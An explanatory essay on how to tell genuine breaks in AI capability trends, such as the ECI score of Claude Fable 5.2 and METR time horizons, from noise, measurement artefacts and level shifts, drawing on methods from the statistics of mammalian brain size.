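# Telling Real Breaks in AI Capability Trends from Noise, Artefacts and Level Shifts: Methods from Brain-Size Statistics

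## What can make a new model or species depart from a trend

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress by fitting a line to the scores of successive models. Evolutionary biologists fit a similar line to the brain and body masses of many species as part of allometry, the study of how one trait changes with body size. When a model or species lies far from the line, both groups have to decide whether the process behind the line has changed or the case only looks unusual.

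Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored above the earlier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general capability score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, or standard tests. It scored 174, and the previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The line that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier record-setting models gives about 168 for that week, so Fable 5.2 scored about six points above it. The line rises 14 points a year, so six points is about five months of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that the score was higher than the earlier trend predicted, but cautioned that it was "just one data point".

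Among mammals the obvious counterpart is the human being. Martin and Isler (2010), in *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*, give this line for 1,129 species of placental mammals, with both masses in grams:

ln(brain mass) = 0.77 × ln(body mass) − 3.03

The line gives a brain of about 245 grams for a body of 65 kilograms. A human of that weight has a brain of about 1,350 grams, five and a half times as much.

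A model that scores above a trend line may be on a higher line, on a steeper line, or on the old line with some luck. Its score alone isn't enough to tell which. The next models after Fable 5.2 might stay six points above the old trend, pull further away from it, or fall back to it. Biologists face the same three possibilities when they compare a large-brained species with its relatives, and they can use the same algebra to separate them.

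### The line and its two numbers

Allometry usually starts from the equation

y = a·x^b

where x is body mass, y is the trait (here brain mass), a is a coefficient and b an exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

log y = log a + b·log x

The slope b measures how fast the trait grows with size. With b = 0.77, doubling body mass multiplies expected brain mass by 2^0.77, or about 1.7, so larger mammals have larger brains in grams but smaller ones as a share of the body. The intercept log a sets the height of the line. For mammals, a is the expected brain mass of a hypothetical one-gram mammal, about 0.05 grams, which means little on its own but matters when comparing groups. If two groups have the same b but different values of a, their brains differ by the same factor at every body size. A point's residual, its vertical distance from the line, also corresponds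 to a ratio on a logarithmic scale. The human residual of 1.7 natural-log units means that the human brain is five and a half times the mass expected for our body size.

An AI trend usually plots score against time instead of size, as score = c + b·t. The slope b is the rate of progress in points per year, and the intercept c is the score at t = 0. Neither number depends on a power law. Researchers in both fields fit a straight line and ask whether its slope or its intercept has changed.

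### Two measures of AI capability

The ECI gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method because any one benchmark separates models only briefly before they all score near 100%. They statistically linked about 40 benchmarks to compare about 200 models. Epoch AI set the units arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that ten points represent the same gain in capability anywhere on it. Because the units are arbitrary, a slope of 14 points a year means nothing by itself, but if the scale is linear, a rise in slope from 7 to 14 would mean that progress had doubled in speed.

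The time horizon measures a model's capability by how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and that the model often finishes them several times faster than a person.

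Time horizons grow exponentially, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a constant doubling time makes a straight line. The original doubling time was about seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the update, models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

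### The possible readings of a departure

Noise alone can put a model above or below a trend line, partly through measurement error and partly because some models turn out better than others. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, the last model on its fitted line, a score of 162.5 with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so the measurement uncertainty is about three points either way. Epoch AI also calculated a 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model in the week Fable 5.2 was released. If the old trend still held, such a model would have a 90% chance of scoring between about 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the upper edge of that range, which is unusual but possible under the old trend.

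A fault in the measure can make a model or species appear to depart from a trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If the ability of successive models improved at an even pace, growth in their time horizons would speed up within the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down, and a forecaster could mistake either change for a break.

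Some errors affect a trend's level much more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or a little over four months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the slope. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bend the line as well as shift it.

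An apparent departure may also come from the reference class, the set of species or models to which the line is fitted. In an example from Martin and Isler, a single line through all placental mammals gives gestation period a slope of about 0.25 against body mass. Separate lines for species with well-developed newborns and species with helpless ones each have a slope of about 0.15. Martin and Isler regard the 0.25 slope as an artefact. The first group has longer pregnancies for its size, and the single line is too steep because its slope also reflects this difference between the groups.

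The choice of comparison group matters as much for Fable 5.2. Its six-point residual is measured from the line for reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, extended to November 2026, reaches only about 146, and the same model is 28 points above it. Some of the human excess also depends on the comparison group, because primates generally have larger brains for their size than other placental mammals.

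If noise, measurement and reference class do not explain the departure, the process itself may have changed. One such change is a level shift, in which the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. For example, resting energy use rises with body mass at essentially the same slope in marsupials as in placental mammals, about 0.75, but is 30–35% lower in marsupials at any given mass. In AI, a one-off improvement that lifts every later model by the same amount would produce a level shift.

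A slope change makes the trend line steeper or flatter, so the gap between the old and new lines keeps growing. It can occur together with a level shift. Epoch AI's lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models were already about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, and they climb at 6 and 14 points a year, respectively. Epoch AI links this acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models.

A smoothly accelerating trend can also be mistaken for a break. Suppose that a score rises by 10 points in one year, then by 12, 14 and 16. A forecaster who extends the average pace of the first two years will expect a total rise of 44 points after four years, eight fewer than the actual 52. That gap can look like evidence of a sudden change, even though the yearly gain grew by a steady two points. Progress did accelerate, but it would be a mistake to look for an event that caused it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge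 this difficulty for their own method of detecting accelerations, which assumes a single breakpoint, a date on which the slope changes.

Biologists usually call a group with its own line a "grade", but some use the word for any separate line, including one with a different slope, which can blur these distinctions. Martin and Isler call the separate scaling relationships grades but keep "grade shift" for lines that are vertically apart. From here on, "level shift" means a move to a higher or lower line with the same slope, "slope change" means a change in steepness, and "break" means a real change of either kind or both.

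### Why it matters whether the level or the slope has changed

Take a trend with slope b and a threshold that lies D points above it. The wait is W = D/b years. A level shift of J points shortens the distance to D − J, so the new wait is

(D − J)/b = W − J/b

The threshold comes forward by J/b years, once, whether it was near or far. Multiplying the slope by r gives instead

D/(r·b) = W/r

which divides all of the remaining wait by r. The saving is W·(1 − 1/r), and it grows with the distance. If both changes began on the same day, the level shift would save more time on near thresholds and the steeper slope more on distant ones, with equality at W = (J/b)·r/(r − 1).

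Fable 5.2 scored 174 when the trend stood at 168 and was rising by 14 points a year. The extra six points could be noise, in which case the old trend continues. They could also be a level shift, which would put the model J/b = 6/14 of a year, or 5.1 months, ahead of the old trend. Or the slope could have doubled to 28. The faster line must also pass through 174, so it would have to have left the old line five months earlier, in June 2026, when the trend stood at 162. The June date follows from the assumed doubling, and the scores give no separate evidence of a break then. The table gives the months from November 2026 until the trend reaches three arbitrary scores.

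| Score to reach | Noise, old trend holds | Level shift of 6 points | Slope doubled since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | 12.0 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 196 | 24.0 | 18.9 | 9.4 |
| 238 | 60.0 | 54.9 | 27.4 |

All three columns are consistent with the same observation, but for a score of 196 they give November 2028, June 2028 and August 2027. The level shift brings the date forward by 5.1 months in every row, while the doubled slope brings it forward by almost nine months in the first row and more than two and a half years in the last.

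Anthropic has tied a safety commitment to the slope of the capability trend. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause of the speedup. A level shift of any size would not meet this condition if progress then continued at the old rate.

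Cotra thinks the evidence on Anthropic's models shows that the company has already crossed the threshold. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026) finds that the company's capability scores jumped substantially with its Mythos models and then rose at 1.63 times the earlier slope. That is less than a doubling, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier slope may already include some help from AI. The disagreement is partly about how much of the rise to attribute to a jump in level and how much to a steeper slope.

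### Where the comparison is weak

The mathematics of lines applies to AI models as well as brains, but much of the biology does not. The most important difference is the horizontal axis. A brain-size line compares species across body size, and most of those species are alive at the same time. A steeper line for one group means that brain mass increases more with body mass in that group, not that brains are evolving faster, and we can't derive a date from it. An AI trend has time on the horizontal axis, so its slope is a speed. The waiting-time formulas above therefore have no direct counterpart in allometry.

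AI trend lines also rest on far fewer data points than brain-size lines. Martin and Isler had 1,129 species, though more than half were bats and rodents. Epoch AI fitted its line for reasoning models to 13 models and its line for non-reasoning models to 10. Both fits leave out weaker releases. The 13 are all frontier models, each of which scored higher than every earlier model when it was released, while the 10 only had to beat earlier non-reasoning models. The model that forecasters most want to judge is also nearly always the latest, so they have no later models to check the line against. Humans are of middling size for a mammal, so a biologist can check the line against both smaller and larger species.

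Closely related species tend to resemble each other, so they are not fully independent evidence. Biologists have methods that account for this using the species' family tree. AI models can also be related, as when two versions are built from the same initial training, but developers also copy ideas from rivals, which a branching tree represents poorly.

Finally, AI developers can and do train for benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that this may lead its index, the ECI, to overestimate some models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the organisation's standard for an employee. The index could still rank the models correctly, and its trend could still show a real acceleration. But a genuine break in the scores does not establish that the ability to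 do useful work changed by as much. Biologists who weigh brains do not have this problem in the same form, because species do not evolve to do well on the measurement.

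## Checking the measure before testing the trend

Biologists who weigh brains usually want to learn about cognition, which weight in grams doesn't measure directly. They have to convert the weight first, and the conversion can create or hide a difference between groups. AI forecasters similarly convert benchmark results into an index or a time horizon, so they need to check the conversion before they test the trend for a break.

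### Relative brain size

Raw brain mass favours large animals such as elephants and whales, and dividing it by body mass favours small ones: *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* puts a shrew's brain at a tenth of its body weight and a man's at 1.9%. In the late 1960s Harry Jerison proposed the encephalization quotient (EQ), which divides the observed brain mass E by the mass expected for an animal of body mass M:

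EQ = E / (a·M^b)

The reasoning in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* is that a bigger body needs more brain tissue for basic functions such as regulating temperature, and that any surplus is capacity for processing information. Jerison set the exponent b at 2/3 and the coefficient a at 0.12, with both masses in grams. His formula predicts a brain of 194 grams for a 65-kilogram human, so an actual brain of 1,350 grams gives an EQ of 7. Martin and Isler's steeper line gives 5.5. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, the human figure is about three when compared with other primates alone.

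The choice of b can reverse a ranking. A 3 kg monkey with a 70 g brain is roughly a capuchin, and a 120 kg ape with a 480 g brain is roughly a gorilla. The ape's brain is 6.9 times as heavy as the monkey's and its body is 40 times as heavy, so the monkey's EQ divided by the ape's is 40^b / 6.9.

| Assumed slope b | Higher EQ | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Monkey | 2.5 |
| 0.67 | Monkey | 1.7 |
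| 0.27 | Ape | 2.5 |

The order flips at a slope of 0.52, although the animals are the same in every row.

In *A farewell to EQ*, van Schaik and colleagues (2021) proposed giving up the EQ because of this slope. A line through many species gives the average brain size at each body size. If larger species also tend to be cleverer, the line includes part of the cognitive difference that the EQ is supposed to reveal. Van Schaik and colleagues argue for a "slope of cognitive equivalence", which connects animals that share a body plan and differ only in size. They think the best available estimate comes from comparing individuals within a species. Earlier researchers had abandoned that approach because estimation error made the slopes too low by an unknown amount. Van Schaik and colleagues controlled for the error and found a slope of about 0.27 for primates. Residuals from that line fitted the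 results of cognitive studies better than the EQ did.

Their proposal assumes that large and small members of one species are about equally clever. The cognitive studies are also uncertain evidence. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, point out that brain size also correlates with sensory processing and motor control, so its correlation with cognitive performance may be spurious.

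The EQ can also change when the brain has not. If a lineage's body size shrinks quickly and its brain shrinks later, its EQ rises for a while. *Why big brains?* describes evidence of such a lag in carnivores, though not in primates. Forecasters who use time horizons should watch for the same problem, because the human completion times used to calculate them could change between versions of the task suite while the models stay the same.

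### Counting neurons

Even absolute brain mass is a poor guide to how many neurons a brain holds. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that belong to neurons and counting them in small samples. By their counts, a capybara, a large rodent, has a 76-gram brain with about 1.6 billion neurons. A rhesus macaque's brain is about 15% heavier, at 87 grams, but holds about 6.4 billion neurons, four times as many.

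The gap between the two orders also grows with size. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons get larger on average, while a primate brain with ten times the neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. On a log-log plot of neuron number against brain mass, the slope is therefore about 0.65 for rodents and 0.96 for primates. A biologist who treats a gram of brain as the same quantity in both orders misses this difference.

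Neuron counts need interpreting too. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, while a human's has about 16 billion. A biologist who counts neurons instead of weighing brains still has to decide which neurons matter for the question.

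### From test scores to a scale

AI researchers have no counterpart to a neuron count, so they infer capability from test results. The usual tool comes from educational testing. In the two-parameter item response model, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly is

probability = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The parameter a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. (These letters have nothing to do with the a and b of allometry.)

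Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each is two units higher in ability than the last. The table shows their scores on an easy test and a hard test, both with a = 1.

| Year | Ability θ | Easy test (b = 0) | Hard test (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

Progress is the same each year, but the yearly gains on the easy test are 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. A forecaster with only that test would report a speed-up in the third year and a slowdown in the fifth. Scores on the hard test barely rise until the fourth year, then surge.

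Solving the formula for θ removes the distortion and gives θ = b + ln(p/(1 − p))/a, where p is the score. But the result depends on a. A rise from 50% to 73% is a gain of one unit if a = 1 and half a unit if a = 2. If the true value for a new test is 2 and the forecaster uses 1, the measured rate of progress will double when the new test replaces the old one, even though the models are improving at the same rate as before.

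Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to whole benchmarks, using a model's average score in place of a probability. They estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on large values. Working with averages let them include benchmarks without published question-level results. It also means splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the data would be the same.

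### Anchoring, saturation and refitting

Benchmark scores alone do not determine the capability scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the benchmarks' slopes. Ho and colleagues anchor the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For its public index, Epoch AI instead fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Moving the anchors after the fit changes every trend's slope by the same factor, so it cannot create or remove a break.

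Anchors affect where the scale looks precise. GPT-5's score has no error because Epoch AI defines it as 150. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 and more than nine points wide for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. A test for a change of slope relies on scores from that early period as much as on recent ones.

Saturation is the loss of information when scores approach 0% or 100%. Errors in the benchmark make it worse. If 7% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 93%. A model at 92% is then almost perfect, but a formula with a ceiling of 100% places it 2.4 above the benchmark's difficulty, in units of 1/a, instead of 4.5, and progress appears to flatten. At the low end, Ho and colleagues think that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well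 on them.

To compare old and new benchmarks, the fit needs scores from models tested on both. Educational testers solve a similar problem by putting some of the same questions into two versions of an exam, as Briggs explains in *IRT Equating using mirt*. If those shared questions become easier or harder over time, the change introduces errors into examinees' scores. *Finding Stability* (Steedle, 2022) examines this problem for the testing organisation ACT. The links between AI benchmarks are much sparser. Ho and colleagues' dataset covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and contains 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or 19%.

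Epoch AI's published data for three mathematics benchmarks shows how weak a single link can be. Only five models have scores on both GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the much harder OTIS Mock AIME. All five score between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second, close to the flat ends of both curves. No model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, which is harder still. The full index can connect these benchmarks through others, but the distance between the old and new ends of the scale depends on a chain of such links.

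Because Epoch AI estimates everything jointly, new results can also change the scores of old models. The data just described covers models up to September 2025. A year later, Llama 2-70B had gone from 116.8 to 113.6 and Vicuna-13B from 99.9 to 93.9. Changes among recent models are more troubling for trends. In the older data, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.8 and o3, released seven months later, scored 144.3, a rise of 7.4 points. In the later data the rise is 10.4 points, 40% more, so a forecaster would have measured a faster pace from the same two releases. Epoch AI had added benchmarks and results in the meantime, but refitting may not account for the whole difference, because Epoch AI may also have changed how it combines different settings of one model.

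According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI published an update on November 4, 2026 that moves the index to a Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for each score. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 appeared a week later, but the trend line it exceeds by six points dates from September. If the 174 comes from the Bayesian model, some of those six points may reflect the change of method. A fair comparison would use a line fitted to the November scores of all the earlier record-setting models.

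### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have already argued at length about whether the choice of measure created apparent breaks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. On many tasks, accuracy stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the climb.

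Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. If only a fully correct answer counts, its expected score is p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the score goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic tasks, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough score.

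Later work supported them only in part. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted performance against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that apparent jumps also arose because some models had seen more training data resembling the test. When they gave all the models the same relevant training before testing, the jumps gradually disappeared. A steep rise under an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence of a break in the underlying skill. It may still matter in practice, since one wrong digit makes the answer to a sum wrong.

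### One possible fault in two measures

The same issue has come up again with the ECI and the time horizon. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and regards this as consistent with a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes on two grounds that these similar changes are good confirmation of each other.

Lewis also objects more generally that neither measure has natural units. To say that progress sped up, a forecaster needs an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount of capability everywhere, as one degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Epoch AI treats the ECI as such a scale, but Lewis thinks its equal units come only from the formula's assumption that every benchmark has an S-curve of the same form once shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, we can tell from the data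 which of two models is better, but not by how much.

The time horizon has real units, minutes, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to them. METR's estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. A logarithmic axis removes this problem, and the logarithm of the horizon follows the ECI closely. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explain 85% of its variation. But using the logarithm is also a choice, and the slope of the trend depends on it.

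More specifically, Lewis argues that both measures may have the same flaw in the same place. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks that need many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an n-step task succeeds with probability p^n. When p rises from 0.90 to 0.95, success on a one-step task rises by 5 percentage points, but success on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%. The longer tasks separate models more sharply, so steady improvement would look faster once models reached them. According to Lewis, METR's scores do bend upwards at about the point where the short tasks run out. He also found that changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, which makes sense if a single curve is fitted to two kinds of task.

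The set of benchmarks behind the ECI changed at around the same time. Many new ones appeared from 2024 on, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and by Lewis's estimate they discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Reasoning models are especially good at these tasks, so an index that gives the tasks more and more weight will rise faster when reasoning models arrive, even if general ability does not. Suppose each of the two measures had a one-in-five chance of showing a false speed-up. Both would show one only one time in 25 if their errors were independent, but could do so as often as one time in five if the same fault affected both.

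Lewis himself calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, and there are good objections to it. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so sharper benchmarks distort it only if those estimates are wrong or the mix of skills has changed. Epoch AI also found a speed-up in a separately built index of mathematics results. In all, three of its four measures accelerated, and the exception was the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Lewis answers that nearly all the benchmarks in the mathematics index date from 2024 or later, which would expose it to the same fault. Even so, he expects the ECI's speed-up to remain if the index used a different curve, and to weaken only mildly if each model were scored only on benchmarks older than itself. A shift towards reasoning may also simply reflect the abilities that matter most in more capable systems.

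The two explanations make different predictions about non-reasoning models. If the scale is stretched above a certain score, these models should also seem to improve faster once they pass it. In Epoch AI's data, the best non-reasoning score rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months to June 2024 and by 7.6 points in the next eight months. A stretched scale would produce this pattern, but so would better ways of training every kind of model, and the pattern depends on a split chosen by eye among ten data points. The agreement between the two measures is still some evidence that progress sped up, though much weaker than two independent confirmations would be. It is weaker evidence for any particular estimate of how much progress sped up.

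### Checks on the scale

A forecaster can begin by redrawing the trend on other scales. Changing only the anchors doesn't help, because it stretches every part of the scale equally. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well, so the data don't establish which shape is right. The forecaster can also calculate how distorted the scale would have to be for the true trend to be straight. For Epoch AI's lines of 6 and 14 points a year, each point above the bend would have to represent only 43% as much capability as a point below it. The forecaster can then judge whether any known fault in the benchmarks is that large. Biologists can similarly repeat a comparison of relative brain size with slopes from 0.27 to 0.77 and keep only the conclusions that hold across that range.

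Dropping benchmarks tests whether one kind of task drives the result. In 100 random selections of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found a median pace of 0.54 of their units a year, against 0.55 with the full set. This suggests the average pace is reliable, but a random selection tends to keep the same mix of skills, and a steady average can hide a change in slope. A stricter check removes a whole family at a time, such as all the coding benchmarks, and recalculates the slopes before and after the supposed break. Anthropic has run benchmark-removal checks on its own index. The mix of benchmarks can matter. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Anthropic's Mythos model on trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding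 and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

The last check is to refit the scale using only the benchmarks and results available at earlier dates. If a break in 2024 shows up in the scale fitted to early 2025 data and in every later version, refitting did not create it. If it appears only after a particular group of benchmarks is added to the scale, the forecaster should examine those benchmarks before looking for a cause in the models. A stricter check is to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, because nobody could have designed those tests around it. But the best models soon get close to 100% on old benchmarks, so this check is weakest for the newest models.

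## Choosing which models or species belong on the line

Even with a sound measure, an analyst can get different slopes from the same dataset by changing which species or models the line is fitted to. In mammals, the line relating brain size to body size is usually shallower among species within one order, such as the carnivores, than across all mammals. AI forecasters face a similar problem when they decide whether to plot every model, only the best ones, or only those from one company.

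### The taxon-level problem

Taxonomists group species into genera, genera into families and families into orders. The slope tends to rise with the taxonomic level of the comparison, a pattern biologists call the taxon-level problem. Mark Pagel and Paul Harvey examined why this happens in 1988, and in 1989 they compared the slopes of different groups of mammals.

*The allometry of brain size in mammals* (Burger, George and colleagues, 2019) compiled brain and body sizes for 1,552 species from 28 orders. The slope was 0.75 across all the species. Within single orders it ranged from 0.24, among bandicoots and their relatives, to 0.81, among bats, with a median of 0.64. Doubling body mass therefore goes with a brain 68% larger on the line for all mammals, but 56% larger within the median order.

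The overall slope is not caused by orders with many species, such as rodents, dominating the line. When Burger and colleagues fitted new lines to the median values of 28 orders, 136 families and 694 genera, all three slopes were close to 0.75. But the line through genera still runs from shrews to whales and includes every difference between orders. The slope usually falls only when the comparison stays within one order.

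Measurement error may explain some of the difference, because close relatives differ little in body size and errors make up a larger share of the differences among them. *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2010) notes that sampling error could produce the shallow slopes at low taxonomic levels. Another proposed explanation is that brain size lags behind body size, though some direct tests found no lag.

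Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, have a simpler explanation. In their data on 1,504 species, the relationship is curved even on logarithmic axes and flattens as animals get larger. One curve for all mammals fitted better than a separate straight line for each order. If they are right, an order of large mammals has a shallow slope because its members are large, and doesn't need a separate scaling rule. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found much the same curve across 4,679 animal species. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, which is closer to the curve's prediction of about 7 than to a straight line's prediction of about 12.

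The level of comparison still matters despite the curve. Baker and colleagues separated the two levels in 376 vertebrate species and found an average slope of 0.41 among individuals of the same species and 0.59 across species. Once they allowed for differences in slope within species, the curve across species disappeared.

### Pooling groups that share a slope

A line fitted to several groups pooled together can be steeper than the line for any one of them. Suppose three groups of mammals have three species each. The table gives the base-10 logarithms of their masses in grams.

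| Group | Log body mass | Log brain mass | Slope within group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 1.3, 1.8, 2.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 2.1, 2.6, 3.1 | 0.5 |

A least-squares line through all nine species has a slope of 0.65, and a line through the three group averages has a slope of 0.80. Each group has a species that weighs 1,000 grams (a log of 3), and the brains of these three species weigh about 32, 63 and 126 grams. B is therefore a level shift above A by a factor of two, and C is the same above B. The groups with bigger brains for their size also have bigger bodies, so the slope of the pooled line reflects the shifts between groups as well as the rise within each group.

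With least squares, the pooled slope is a weighted average:

pooled slope = w × (slope within groups) + (1 − w) × (slope through group averages)

Here w is the within-group share of the total squared deviation in log body mass. In the example w is one half, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Martin and Isler regard the 0.25 slope for gestation period as an artefact with the same cause, which they call grade confusion.

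The pooled line also gives misleading residuals for individual species. The largest species in C has a residual of zero, although its brain is twice as heavy as B's line predicts. The largest species in A is typical of its group, but its brain is half as heavy as the pooled line predicts.

Pooling can also flatten a line. In the example, the pooled slope would be 0.35 if the groups with bigger bodies had the lower levels instead. *On the Relationships of Postcanine Tooth Size with Dietary Quality* reports that the slope relating cheek-tooth area to brain mass is close to one within each smaller group of primates, but only 0.56 across all nonhuman primates by ordinary least squares.

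If we replace body masses with release dates, the nine points could be three families of AI models that improve at the same rate, with each new family starting from a higher level. A forecaster who wants to know how fast developers improve an existing family needs the slope of 0.5. New families also contribute to progress in the best available model, so a steeper slope is real when forecasting that, but it lasts only as long as new families keep arriving.

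### The dispute over human frontal lobes

Biologists have disagreed for years about whether humans have unusually large frontal lobes, and much of the disagreement is about what to compare them with. The frontal lobe is the part of the brain in front of a groove called the central sulcus. It is three to four times as large in humans as in great apes, but the rest of the human brain is much larger too. According to *Frontal Lobe Size*, from the human-origins research centre CARTA, the lobe makes up about 35–38.5% of the human cerebral hemispheres, which is not clearly outside the range for great apes. Most of the dispute is about the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the lobe, which is involved in language, imagination and complex decisions.

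*Human frontal lobes are not relatively large* (Barton and Venditti, 2013) concluded that the human frontal lobe and its parts are the size expected from the rest of the brain. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (Gabi and colleagues, 2016) reached a similar conclusion by counting cells. *Is the prefrontal cortex especially enlarged in the human brain?* (Passingham and Smaers, 2014) and *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans* (Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues, 2017) found that the human prefrontal cortex is larger than expected.

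| Study | Comparison group | Scaled against | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and Venditti | Other species in five data sets | Other brain structures | As expected |
| Gabi and colleagues | Other primates | Neurons in the whole cortex | About 8% of neurons, as in other primates |
| Passingham and Smaers | Monkeys alone, then monkeys and apes | Primary visual cortex, and areas connected to the prefrontal cortex | Larger than expected with either group |
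| Smaers and colleagues | Monkeys and lesser apes | Visual, motor and association areas, and the rest of the cortex | Larger than expected, but borderline in one test against the rest of the cortex |

The two sides also draw the edge of the prefrontal cortex in different places. Smaers and colleagues prefer a boundary based on the tissue's cell structure. They object that earlier studies counted all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, as prefrontal. The human prefrontal cortex extends further back than that of other primates, so this boundary leaves out more of it in humans.

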